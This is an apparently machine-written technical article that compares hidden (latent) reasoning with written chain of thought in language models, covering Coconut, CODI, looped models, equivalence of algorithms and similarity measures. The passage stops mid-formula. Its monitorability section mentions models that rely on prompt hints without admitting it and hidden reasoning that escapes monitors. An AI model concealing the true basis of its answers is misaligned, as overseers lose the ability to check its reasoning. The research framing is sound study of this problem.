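# Measuring whether hidden reasoning computes the same thing as written reasoning

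## Hidden and written reasoning in language models

Large language models do better on multi-step problems when they write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. This is called written reasoning, or explicit chain of thought. Some newer models use hidden reasoning, or latent reasoning, in which they keep the intermediate computation in vectors and pass these on without turning them into text. Developers train many of these models by starting from worked solutions in text and gradually removing the text, or by training a written and a hidden mode side by side. This raises the question of whether the hidden process still goes through the steps that the text used to show or reaches the same answers another way.

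### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token it looks up an embedding, a vector of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 Small, the 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this research runs). The vector then goes through a stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2 Small. In each layer an operation called attention mixes in information from earlier positions in the text, and a small network then transforms the vector at each position on its own. The vector that the model computes at a given layer and position is a hidden state. From the last layer's hidden state at position $t$, written $h_t$, the model gets its probabilities for the next token:

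$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t)$$

The matrix $W$ is the output layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process on the longer text.

A model with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares written reasoning to a scratchpad. The model does the first part of a problem, writes down the result and takes it back in as input. The result enters at the first layer, so the next part of the problem gets a full pass. Existing frontier models reason this way, in English, according to *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (Chivers, 2026).

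The scratchpad picture is incomplete, because a model that writes out its steps also carries hidden information forward through attention to vectors at earlier positions. Only the written token is fed back into the model at the first layer.

*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways a model can answer a question such as 12 × 3. It can produce 36 directly, or write 6 + 30 and then 36. It can also be trained on the partial products but output only 36 at test time, after some computation in its hidden states. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines both written and hidden reasoning as producing a trace and then an answer, and distinguishes them by whether the trace appears as text. This definition does not guarantee that the two traces contain the same steps.

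A vector can hold more information than a word. In *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025) estimate that a token holds about 15 bits and a hidden state of 2,560 numbers holds about 41,000, roughly 2,700 times as many. These figures are storage capacities, not measurements of what any model uses. Still, a hidden step could in principle hold several candidate steps at once, or something that can't be put into words.

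### Coconut

Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", comes from Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. It changes one thing about how a model generates. Normally the model converts $h_t$ into a token and then looks up that token's embedding as its next input. In latent mode Coconut skips both conversions and uses $h_t$ itself as the next input. If a marker that opens latent mode sits at position $i$, the inputs up to position $t$ are

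$$e(x_1), \dots, e(x_i),\; h_i,\; h_{i+1}, \dots, h_{t-1}$$

where $e(x)$ is the embedding of token $x$. Each vector fed back in this way is a latent thought. It goes through all the layers as a token would, later positions can attend to it, and the final hidden state at its position becomes the next latent thought. After a preset number of these, a closing marker switches the model back to text and it writes its answer.

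An ordinary language model isn't trained to take its own hidden states as input, so Hao and colleagues introduce them in stages. In one problem from their arithmetic training set, 30% of 600 employees got promoted, 10% received a bonus, and the question is how many got neither. The written solution has four equations. The first, 600 × 30 / 100 = 180, gives the number promoted, and the second, 600 × 10 / 100 = 60, gives the number who received a bonus. The third adds the two groups to get 240, and the fourth subtracts that total from 600 to get 360.

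The model first learns to write all four equations and then the answer. The next stage replaces the first equation with two latent thoughts. The following two stages do the same for the second and third equations, bringing the total to four and then six latent thoughts. The last stage removes the remaining text, including the fourth equation, without adding latent thoughts, so the model goes from six latent thoughts straight to the answer.

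Training scores only the text that follows the latent thoughts. Hao and colleagues stress that this objective pushes a latent thought to help predict the later text rather than to compress the step it replaced. A vector encoding "180" would help with that prediction, but so might a vector encoding quite different information from which the later equations follow. Training in stages also made a large difference to accuracy. GPT-2 scored 34.1% on the arithmetic test with the stages but only 14.4% when trained in the final format from the start, which was below the 16.5% scored by a model that answered without reasoning.

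### CODI

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) drops the stages and trains a single network to work in both modes. In the written pass, the network gets the question, the written steps, the phrase "The answer is:" and the answer. In the hidden pass, it gets the question, generates six latent thoughts, and then gets the same phrase and answer. The feedback works as in Coconut, except that a small two-layer network transforms each hidden state before it goes back in.

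Both passes learn by predicting text, and a third term in the training loss ties them together. It applies at the colon of "The answer is:", the last position before the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M} \left|\, \mathrm{sg}[h^{l}_{\text{written}}] - h^{l}_{\text{hidden}} \right|$$

The sum runs over the $M$ layers, and the bars stand for the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding entries of the two vectors. The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", means that this term moves the hidden pass towards the written one, not the reverse. Hidden states differ a lot in size from layer to layer, so the team also divides by the standard deviation of the written pass's states.

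Most of CODI's gain depends on this penalty. Without it, GPT-2's accuracy fell from 43.7% to 24.5%, although the model still wrote its steps well. Learning to write out solutions evidently did not by itself teach the model to reason in latent thoughts.

The training data also leave out the last written step, so CODI has to do that step internally even in its written mode. For the employee problem, the text would stop at 240, before the final subtraction. Shen and colleagues left the last equation out to keep the hidden state at the colon from simply copying its result. When they kept the equation in, accuracy dropped to 31.7%.

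CODI's published loss aligns hidden states at one token, after the reasoning is over, so two different computations could produce the same state there. Descriptions of CODI can make the match sound closer than it is. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which studies Coconut and CODI on models of up to four billion parameters, describes CODI as aligning hidden states "at specific reasoning steps". A later variant, SIM-CoT, supervises the latent reasoning more closely. According to Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, a separate decoder learns to reconstruct each written step from the latent thought in the same position.

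### Looped models

The other main kind of hidden reasoner is the looped or recurrent-depth model, which runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers read the input, a block of four layers repeats, and two more layers produce the output. With 32 repetitions, the model runs 132 layers in sequence, using only eight distinct ones. The Ouro models in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeat their whole stack of layers and learn when to stop. Looping adds depth at each position, whereas Coconut and CODI add new positions. Looped models also don't need worked solutions for training, so there is no obvious written process to compare them with.

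### The two test beds

Most of the comparisons use one of two datasets. One is GSM8K-Aug, an enlarged version of GSM8K, which is a collection of grade-school word problems. Deng and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 400,000 more problems in the same format and then cleaned the result. Coconut and CODI train on a version with about 385,000 problems, whose solutions are cut down to equations like those above. The test set is the original 1,319 questions. Equations suit this research because each has definite operands and a definite result that researchers can look for in a vector. The order of steps can vary, however. In the employee problem, 60 could come before 180. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, drew on a collection of alternative solutions and ended up with one to ten valid ones per problem, with a median of five. Researchers therefore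 have to choose the counterpart, the written process they compare a hidden reasoner with.

Hao and colleagues made ProsQA to test search. Each question lists statements about invented categories and asks which of two categories a named individual belongs to. In one example, the useful statements are that Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus and every brimpus is a lempus, and the question is whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. The other statements lead to other categories. The statements form a graph with an arrow for every "is a", and an average question has 23 nodes and 36 arrows. A path always connects the individual to the right answer and never to the wrong one, and the shortest path averages 3.8 arrows. The dataset has 17,886 training questions and 500 test questions. Guessing gets half of the questions right.

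### How accurate hidden reasoners are

Dilgren and Wiegreffe compared answering directly, with written reasoning and with hidden reasoning on GPT-2 Small and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters. They trained every version themselves except one published CODI model.

| Base model | How it answers | GSM8K-Aug | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Directly | 16.8% | 76.0% |
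| GPT-2 Small | Written steps | 41.6% | 74.2% |
| GPT-2 Small | Coconut | 33.1% | 98.0% |
| GPT-2 Small | CODI | 42.2% | 81.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Directly | 30.1% | 87.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Written steps | 59.4% | 95.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Coconut | 35.7% | 97.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | CODI | 56.0% | 99.0% |

On arithmetic, CODI performs about as well as written reasoning on the smaller model and slightly worse on the larger one, while Coconut performs much worse on both. On ProsQA, both hidden-reasoning methods outperform written reasoning. They also use fewer tokens. On arithmetic with GPT-2, written reasoning took 31 tokens per problem, Coconut 9 and CODI 12. These results don't establish whether the latent thoughts were responsible for this performance, since training on worked solutions could have improved the model in other ways.

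The Coconut figure for Llama is uncertain, since Dilgren and Wiegreffe got 35.7% where the CODI team had published 45.3%. It is also unclear whether the method's benefit holds in larger models. Hao and colleagues report that on arithmetic, Coconut raised a three-billion-parameter Llama from 26.0% to 31.7% over direct answering, but raised an eight-billion-parameter one only from 42.2% to 43.6%. They suspect that heavy pretraining on language makes the switch to latent thoughts harder. All these models are small by 2026 standards.

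Two systems can also get similar test scores after learning different things from the same problems. In Shen and colleagues' own runs on GPT-2, the written reasoner scored 44.1% on the arithmetic test and CODI scored 43.7%. But on the training problems, the written reasoner scored 99.1% and CODI 81.5%. The team attributes this gap to CODI memorising less, because it has no exact text to imitate.

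### Why the comparison matters

A person or a program can read a written chain of thought and look for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a task. When the reasoning is hidden, they can read only the answer. In September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), quoting TechCrunch's account of the report, calls the technique "recurrent depth". Hashim quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

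If a hidden reasoner went through the same steps as its written counterpart, people could read the counterpart as a guide to it, although written reasoning can itself misreport what a model does. Ferreira and colleagues studied this problem by adding a sentence to the prompt in which the user suggests the correct answer. On commonsense questions, this hint raised a written reasoner's accuracy from 62.9% to 86.4%. Earlier studies that they cite found that models often rely on such hints without mentioning them in their reasoning. Detecting this reliance depended less on written text than one might expect. After all the models were trained further to rely on hints, a small classifier that read the hidden states at the answer detected the reliance most consistently, for both written and hidden reasoners.

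Research on written reasoning uses "faithfulness" to mean that a model's text agrees with its own computation. In comparisons between a hidden reasoner and its written counterpart, faithfulness means that the two processes agree in the steps that produce the answer. A hidden reasoner could reproduce every equation in the counterpart's text and still be unfaithful if the counterpart took its answer from a hint rather than from those equations.

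## What computing the same thing can mean

A team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then every member recruits 2 further people. How large is the team? We can solve this in three steps by adding 3 and 5 to get 8 members, multiplying 8 by 2 to get 16 recruits, and adding 8 and 16 to get 24. We can also solve it in two steps by adding 3 and 5 to get 8, then multiplying by 3 because each member has become three people. Both methods give 24, but only the first produces 16 as an intermediate result.

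Suppose a model writes out the three-step route, and a hidden reasoner trained on such text also answers 24. The claim that the two systems "do the same computation" could mean at least five things: that they share answers, intermediate values, dependencies between those values, an algorithm, or vectors. Each claim is stronger than the one before, and evidence for one doesn't establish the next.

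### Five claims of increasing strength

Two systems give the same answers if they agree on every problem, including the ones they get wrong. The two routes agree whatever the numbers are. With $x$ founders, $y$ early recruits and $z$ recruits per member,

$$(x+y) + (x+y)z = (x+y)(1+z)$$

so correct answers alone can never separate them. Mistakes sometimes can. A system that has wrongly learned that 8 × 2 is 18 will answer 26 by the three-step route and still answer 24 by the two-step route. A shared mistake is weaker evidence than it looks, though. A system answers 16 if it stops the three-step route too early, but also if it takes the two-step route and multiplies by 2 instead of 3. Matching answers don't even show that the hidden steps did anything. On logical reasoning problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that Coconut and CODI can give the same final answers without using their latent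 thoughts at all.

Two processes share intermediate values if 8 and 16 both occur somewhere in each, and the two routes differ in this respect. A claim that two processes share intermediate values can also be partly true. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that on some tasks that chain five or seven operations, CODI's latent thoughts tend to reveal the last two intermediate values rather than the full series.

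Two systems can contain the same values and use them differently. For example, a system might compute 16, leave it unused, and get 24 from 8 × 3. It contains all the numbers of the three-step route, but its answer doesn't depend on the 16. The order of steps should matter only where one step depends on another. In the employee problem from the previous section, 180 and 60 can come in either order because neither depends on the other, but their sum, 240, has to come after both.

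Two systems with the same dependencies can still use different algorithms. Both might derive 16 from 8 and 2 and pass it to the same final addition, but one adds 8 to itself while the other looks up the product in a memorised table. If each member recruits 200 people instead of 2, the table may have no entry, whereas repeated addition still works but takes longer.

Finally, the same algorithm can run on different vectors. Say that one part of a network stores a result as a vector $h$ and the next part reads it through a matrix $W$. Take any rotation $Q$, store $Qh$ instead, and change the reading matrix to $WQ^{\top}$. Because $Q^{\top}Q$ is the identity matrix,

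$$(WQ^{\top})(Qh) = Wh$$

Every entry of a stored vector can change while the next part of the network still receives exactly what it received before. Nothing makes two networks that start training from different random weights use the same coordinates, and if their hidden states differ in length, the vectors cannot be equal. Equal vectors are strong evidence of the same computation only if they are equal throughout the process, and CODI's training aligns them at only one point.

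A few tests separate the three-step route, the two-step route and the system that computes 16 without using it:

| Test | Three-step route | Two-step route | Two-step route with an unused 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to the original problem | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Does 16 occur? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Answer if 8 × 2 wrongly gives 18 | 26 | 24 | 24 |
| Answer if 9 replaces 8 before any further step | 27 | 27 | 27 |
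| Answer if 20 replaces 16 | 28 | No 16 to replace | 24 |

Replacing the 8 shows that the answer depends on it, but all three systems respond the same way. Only replacing the 16 shows whether a system uses that value or merely contains it. Interchange interventions, explained in a later section, apply this kind of replacement to every variable in a proposed algorithm.

### Marr's levels and Pylyshyn's two equivalences

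Cognitive scientists met the same problem when they tried to model human thought. The vision researcher David Marr held that one has to describe a nervous system at several levels. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) lists four: the nature of the computation, the algorithms that implement it, the mechanisms to which an algorithm is committed, and the hardware. The University of Basel's *Blueprints of the Mind* sets out the familiar later version, which has three. The computational level describes the goal of a process, the algorithmic level its representations and procedure, and the implementation level their physical realisation.

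The two routes to 24 match at Marr's computational level but differ at his algorithmic level. Rotating the vectors changes only the implementation. But Marr's scheme is too coarse to settle most disputes about hidden reasoning, because intermediate values, dependencies and operations all belong to the algorithmic level.

Zenon Pylyshyn, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, made a related distinction between weak and strong equivalence. A model of the mind is weakly equivalent to a person if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs. It is strongly equivalent if it also runs the same program, with the same internal states, even if the hardware differs. Dawson (2022), in *What Is Cognitive Psychology*, discusses three kinds of evidence for strong equivalence: relative complexity, errors and intermediate states.

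Relative complexity concerns which problems are harder or slower than others. Marr (1982) describes an experiment in which people judged whether two drawings showed the same object in different orientations. Their response time rose linearly with the angle between the orientations, which suggested to the investigators that people rotate a mental image step by step. This kind of evidence is harder to get from a hidden reasoner. CODI runs six latent thoughts whether a problem is easy or hard, so its response time reveals little. Researchers can still check whether its accuracy falls on the problems that a proposed route would make difficult.

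*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that processing times and verbal reports can't decide between computational models unless the states in those models correspond to types of brain state. If so, psychologists would have to study the brain as well as the procedure. People who study language models are better placed because they can record and overwrite any hidden state, but they still have to establish which vectors stand for 8 and which for 16.

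### Why no single definition of "the same algorithm" will do

Strong equivalence requires a standard for when two programs count as the same. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no precise equivalence relation captures the ordinary idea of sameness.

Their main example is Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The usual version divides and keeps the remainder. For 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. Euclid's own version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal, so it goes from 48 to 30 to 12. This version is slower, but a child who can't yet divide could carry it out. Mathematicians still call both versions the Euclidean algorithm. On a very simple machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly,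 so the two versions become the same.

Blass and colleagues conclude that "different purposes will yield different notions of sameness". Suppose one program uses the output of another. It can store that output in full, which is fast but takes a lot of memory, or recompute each character when needed, which saves memory but takes longer. A programmer short of memory or time would call these different algorithms, while one with plenty of both might call the choice an implementation detail.

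Even for a fixed purpose, it can be hard to say whether two algorithms are the same. One way to sort exam papers is to split them into small stacks, sort each stack by inserting papers one at a time, and merge the results. With one paper per stack, this is mergesort. With all the papers in one stack, it is insertion sort. A slight change in stack size never seems to produce a new algorithm, but enough of these changes turn mergesort into insertion sort. An equivalence relation must be transitive, so if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. If every slight change leaves the algorithm the same, then mergesort and insertion sort must also be the same.

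Exact definitions exist for restricted kinds of program. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) gives one under which equivalent programs compute the same function in the same number of steps, but presents the resulting concept only as a reasonable approximation to the intuitive one. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* places all candidate definitions between two extremes, one that counts no two programs as the same and one that counts programs as the same whenever they perform the same operation. Blass and colleagues also considered a suggestion that two algorithms are the same when they go through the same states step by step, but found it too strict because it would separate the two versions of Euclid's algorithm.

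The argument is strongest for borderline cases. Anyone who wants to know whether a system computed the number of new recruits will agree that the routes to 24 differ. Researchers therefore have to say what the comparison is for and how detailed a description they need, and they can't use one similarity score for all of the following purposes. A monitor that uses written steps as a guide to a hidden process needs the values on which the answer depends, but doesn't need matching coordinates. Predicting failures on unfamiliar problems requires knowing the operations, since a memorised table and repeated addition fail on different inputs. Feeding one model's hidden states into another requires their vectors to match, at least after some translation between them.

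### The clock and the pizza

A real dispute of this kind has arisen over small neural networks. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. Their clock had 59 numbers instead of 12. The two networks they examined most closely both learned to place the numbers around circles, with the number $a$ at the angle $wa$, where $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/59$.

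In the clock algorithm, a network adds the two angles. On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The total is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. To add the angles, the network must multiply the coordinates of one point by those of the other.

The pizza algorithm instead takes the point halfway between the two numbers. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network can find the answer from the slice that contains the midpoint. This needs absolute values rather than products. The algorithm works badly when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the slices meet.

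The two algorithms give a candidate answer $c$ these scores:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\right|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

Both scores are highest at the correct $c$. The extra factor in the pizza score shrinks as $a$ and $b$ approach opposite sides of the circle. Networks make up for this by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues cut the pizza network down to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. The complete pizza network and the clock network both got every sum right.

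Accuracy therefore couldn't distinguish the networks, but two other measures did. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly the score responds to small changes in the first number's vector and in the second's. It was 99.37% for the pizza network and 33.36% for the clock network. Distance irrelevance is the spread of correct-answer scores among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, divided by the spread over all pairs. A low value means the score depends heavily on the difference, as the pizza formula predicts. It was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network.

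*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats the clock and the pizza as versions of one algorithm that differ only in low-level detail. It describes both as an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. In both networks, each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and the groups together pick out one.

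Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that the clock algorithm occurs naturally in practice. In the published clock and pizza networks, they found that neurons of the same frequency formed the same flat disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. In a larger comparison of 703 trained networks, the two designs were also nearly indistinguishable in which pairs of numbers activated their neurons most. A different design, which receives the two numbers side by side, formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still group it with the other two because a linear projection turns the torus into the disc.

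Part of this disagreement is about a factual question, whether the supposed clock network adds angles by multiplying coordinates. The rest is about how much detail counts. A disc and a torus are the same only if we ignore what the projection discards. The differences Zhong and colleagues measured between the networks are also still somewhat useful for prediction. After they reduced each network to a single circle, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between the two numbers, while the clock network's accuracy did not vary with the difference.

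### Three possible counterparts

Researchers could compare hidden reasoning with the reference solution in the dataset, the text the model writes when it reasons in words, or the computation inside the model while it writes that text.

The reference solution, the model's written steps and its internal computation can all differ on one problem. The reference solution might go through 8, 16 and 24. The model, when asked to show its steps, might write 3 + 5 = 8 and 8 × 3 = 24. It might have already computed 24 internally before writing the multiplication. A model whose hidden reasoning computes 16 would then match the reference solution but not its own written steps.

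Reference solutions are fixed and easy to check, but a mismatch may mean only that the hidden reasoner used another valid solution. The model's own text is the natural comparison for anyone who hopes to read it instead of the hidden process. Some methods compare the hidden states from hidden reasoning with those from written reasoning, but a match between them doesn't establish that the text correctly describes the computation behind it.

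Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, distinguishes between the written text, the path of hidden states behind it, and the amount of sequential computation. Wang argues that researchers should treat the hidden path as the reasoning by default. The evidence includes work in which researchers could predict from hidden states whether an answer would be correct before the model had finished writing the relevant steps. Wang presents this view as a working hypothesis with exceptions. For example, the text is part of the process when a separate program must execute the written steps to get the answer.

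Wang cites results in which meaningless filler tokens preserve much of the benefit of written reasoning on some tasks. A hidden reasoner could therefore match a written one in accuracy because both had extra passes through the network, even if they used those passes for different things. To rule this out, an experiment has to hold the number of passes fixed and change what they contain.

### When a different route is an advantage

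Text presents steps one after another, even when the problem doesn't require it. In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2025) make this precise by treating a problem as a graph. Each node is an intermediate result, and arrows lead to it from the results it depends on. The size of the graph is the number of nodes, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of arrows. Adding 64 numbers in pairs, for instance, takes 63 additions but only six rounds, because 32 additions can happen at once, then 16, and so on.

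Xu and Sato prove that a written reasoner can solve such a problem in a number of steps proportional to the graph's size, writing one result at a time. A hidden reasoner can solve it in a number of rounds proportional to the graph's depth, because one vector can hold several results. In their construction, however, the hidden reasoner's parameter count grows with the graph's size, because the network must be large enough to compute many nodes in parallel.

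These constructions show how many steps are enough. To show that text can't always catch up, Xu and Sato use a family of problem classes called $\mathsf{TC}^k$. A yes-or-no problem belongs to $\mathsf{TC}^k$ if circuits of simple threshold gates can solve it with a depth of order $(\log n)^k$, where $n$ is the length of the input, and a number of gates that grows only polynomially. For the same number of steps, they find

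$$\text{written}[\log^k n] \subseteq \mathsf{TC}^{k-1} \subseteq \mathsf{TC}^{k} = \text{hidden}[\log^k n]$$

Hidden reasoning is strictly more powerful here if $\mathsf{TC}^{k-1}$ is strictly smaller than $\mathsf{TC}^k$, a standard assumption that the proof does not establish. The comparison is also in steps, not total work. A looped model recomputes the whole sequence in every round, although Xu and Sato argue that modern hardware makes the waiting time comparable.

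Their experiments used looped models, which they found easier to train than Coconut, and the results fit the theory. In deciding whether a path connects two points in a 32-point graph, a looped model reached 95.8% accuracy with four loops and 99.0% with six. Written reasoning reached 81.4% with 16 steps and 100% with 64. On arithmetic expressions, the looped model reached 99.4% with four loops, while written reasoning reached 82.5% with 64 steps.

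Written reasoning has its own advantage, because a model can choose its tokens at random and so use repeated sampling to estimate quantities such as the number of solutions to a set of constraints. Xu and Sato treat latent steps as deterministic and prove, under a further complexity assumption, that written reasoning can approximate some counts that hidden reasoning can't approximate in any polynomial number of steps.

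Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, show what a parallel hidden process could look like on graph-search problems like those in ProsQA. They construct a two-layer network whose latent thought after $c$ steps is

$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}}\sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

where $V_c$ is the set of all nodes within $c$ arrows of the start, $|V_c|$ is their number and $u_v$ is the embedding of node $v$. The embeddings are at right angles to one another, so adding them doesn't mix up the nodes. In the example about Tom, the first latent thought would contain "terpus" along with every other category to which Tom directly belongs, and the second would add everything one arrow further on. A written reasoner has to name one category at a time and may follow a branch that leads nowhere.

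The construction needs $D$ latent thoughts, where $D$ is the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between two connected nodes. The best known construction for written reasoning in a network of fixed depth needs on the order of $n^2$ steps for $n$ nodes. No one had shown that written reasoning requires that many steps, so the comparison is only between known methods and does not prove that text must be slower. A network that can represent such a search may not learn it. A later section covers the experiments on whether Coconut does.

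A hidden reasoner that worked this way would reach the right answer by a sound method that no single written path describes. It would also score poorly on a test that requires each latent thought to contain exactly one written step. In the employee problem, such a test would penalize the reasoner if 180 and 60 both appeared in the first latent thought, even though computing them together is the quicker way to reach 240.

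## How RSA and CKA compare two sets of hidden states

Unlike a search for one written step in each latent thought, representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA) don't require researchers to know beforehand what each vector should contain. With either method, researchers give two systems the same problems and record one hidden state per problem from each system. They then check whether problems with similar states in one system also have similar states in the other.

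An invented example with four problems is small enough to work through by hand. Each problem has a surface feature $s$ and an intermediate value $m$, and each of these is either 1 or −1. Say that $s$ records whether the problem is about people or money, and $m$ whether its first subtotal is even or odd. The answer depends only on $m$. A written reasoner and two hidden reasoners, A and B, each store two numbers per problem:

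| Problem | $s$ | $m$ | Written: $(3s, m)$ | A: $(3s, 0)$ | B: $(s, 3m)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | (3, 1) | (3, 0) | (1, 3) |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | (3, −1) | (3, 0) | (1, −3) |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | (−3, 1) | (−3, 0) | (−1, 3) |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | (−3, −1) | (−3, 0) | (−1, −3) |

A has lost the subtotal, so its states for problems 1 and 2 are identical. B has all the information the written reasoner has, but with $m$ large and $s$ small. B is the better match if we want to know whether a hidden reasoner has worked out the subtotal, but RSA and CKA both give A the higher similarity score.

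### Why the raw vectors don't line up

Subtracting one state from another, entry by entry, is an unreliable comparison even if the two systems differ only in the order of their entries. If the written reasoner stored $(m, 3s)$ instead of $(3s, m)$, its state for problem 1 would be (1, 3) instead of (3, 1), and the subtraction would show a difference although nothing important had changed. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) uses this kind of reordering to explain why two networks can receive the same inputs and still have no direct correspondence between their neurons. A rotation, as in the previous section, causes the same problem by mixing all the entries. Vectors of different lengths can't be subtracted at all.

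Neuroscientists faced this problem when they tried to test computer models against brain recordings. A model has artificial units, a brain scanner measures activity in small cubes of tissue, and there is no known mapping between the units and the cubes. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed RSA in *Representational similarity analysis* to relate the two without such a mapping.

CODI is a partial exception because a single network runs both its written and hidden modes, so the same entry of the hidden state at the same layer feeds the same weights in either mode. Its training loss can therefore subtract one state from the other. But the network could still store a subtotal in one direction after just reading it as a token and in another after computing it in a latent thought.

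### RSA: correlate two tables of distances

RSA replaces each system's vectors with a table of distances between problems. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure for brain data, and it applies directly to hidden states. For each system, researchers compute the distance between its states for every pair of problems to fill its table. They then correlate the two tables. Each table is symmetric, with zeros along the diagonal, so the correlation uses only the entries on one side of the diagonal. Four problems give six pairs, and the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K give 869,221.

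The example uses squared Euclidean distance, the sum of the squared differences between entries. In the written reasoner, problems 1 and 2 have the states (3, 1) and (3, −1), so the squared distance is $0^2 + 2^2 = 4$. Problems 1 and 3 differ only in the first entry, by 6, which gives 36. Problems 1 and 4 differ in both entries, which gives $36 + 4 = 40$.

| Pairs of problems | Differ in | Written | A | B |
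|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 and 3–4 | $m$ | 4 | 0 | 36 |
| 1–3 and 2–4 | $s$ | 36 | 36 | 4 |
| 1–4 and 2–3 | both | 40 | 36 | 40 |

To get the Pearson correlation, we subtract each column's average. The written column averages 26.67, leaving −22.67, 9.33 and 13.33. Column A averages 24, leaving −24, 12 and 12. Column B also averages 26.67, and leaves 9.33, −22.67 and 13.33. Every value occurs twice, which makes no difference to the correlation, so we can use each once:

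$$r_A = \frac{(-22.67)(-24) + (9.33)(12) + (13.33)(12)}{\sqrt{778.7 \times 864}} = \frac{816}{820.2} \approx 0.99$$

$$r_B = \frac{(-22.67)(9.33) + (9.33)(-22.67) + (13.33)^2}{778.7} = \frac{-245.3}{778.7} \approx -0.32$$

The denominators come from the sums of squared deviations, which are 778.7 for both the written reasoner and B, and 864 for A. The reasoner without the intermediate value scores nearly perfectly, while the one with all the information has a negative score.

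Nili and colleagues prefer to correlate the ranks of the distances rather than the distances themselves, because a brain scanner may distort distances while keeping their order. This matters less for language models, whose hidden states researchers can record exactly, but rank correlation remains common. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), a critique of similarity analysis in neuroscience, defines RSA by Spearman's rank correlation. In the example, Spearman's correlation is 0.87 for A and 0.50 for B, so switching to ranks changes B's score from negative to positive even though the states are the same.

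A's table has only two distinct distances, 0 and 36, so it contains ties. Nili and colleagues warn that most correlation measures can give too high a score to a simplified model that produces ties. They recommend Kendall's $\tau_A$, which counts the pairs of distances that have the same order in both tables, subtracts those with the opposite order, and divides by the total number of pairs, including ties. Using it lowers A's score to 0.53 and B's to 0.27, which narrows the gap but leaves A ahead.

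### Linear CKA: the cosine between two tables of dot products

CKA starts from dot products instead of distances. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for comparing neural networks. We put one system's states in a matrix $X$, with a row for each problem and a column for each entry of the state, and subtract each column's average to remove anything that all the states have in common. We do the same for the other system to get $Y$. The two matrices must have the same number of rows but can have different numbers of columns.

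The table $XX^{\top}$ then holds the dot product of every pair of states. An entry is large and positive if two problems move the state away from the average in the same direction, and negative if they move it in opposite directions. Linear CKA is

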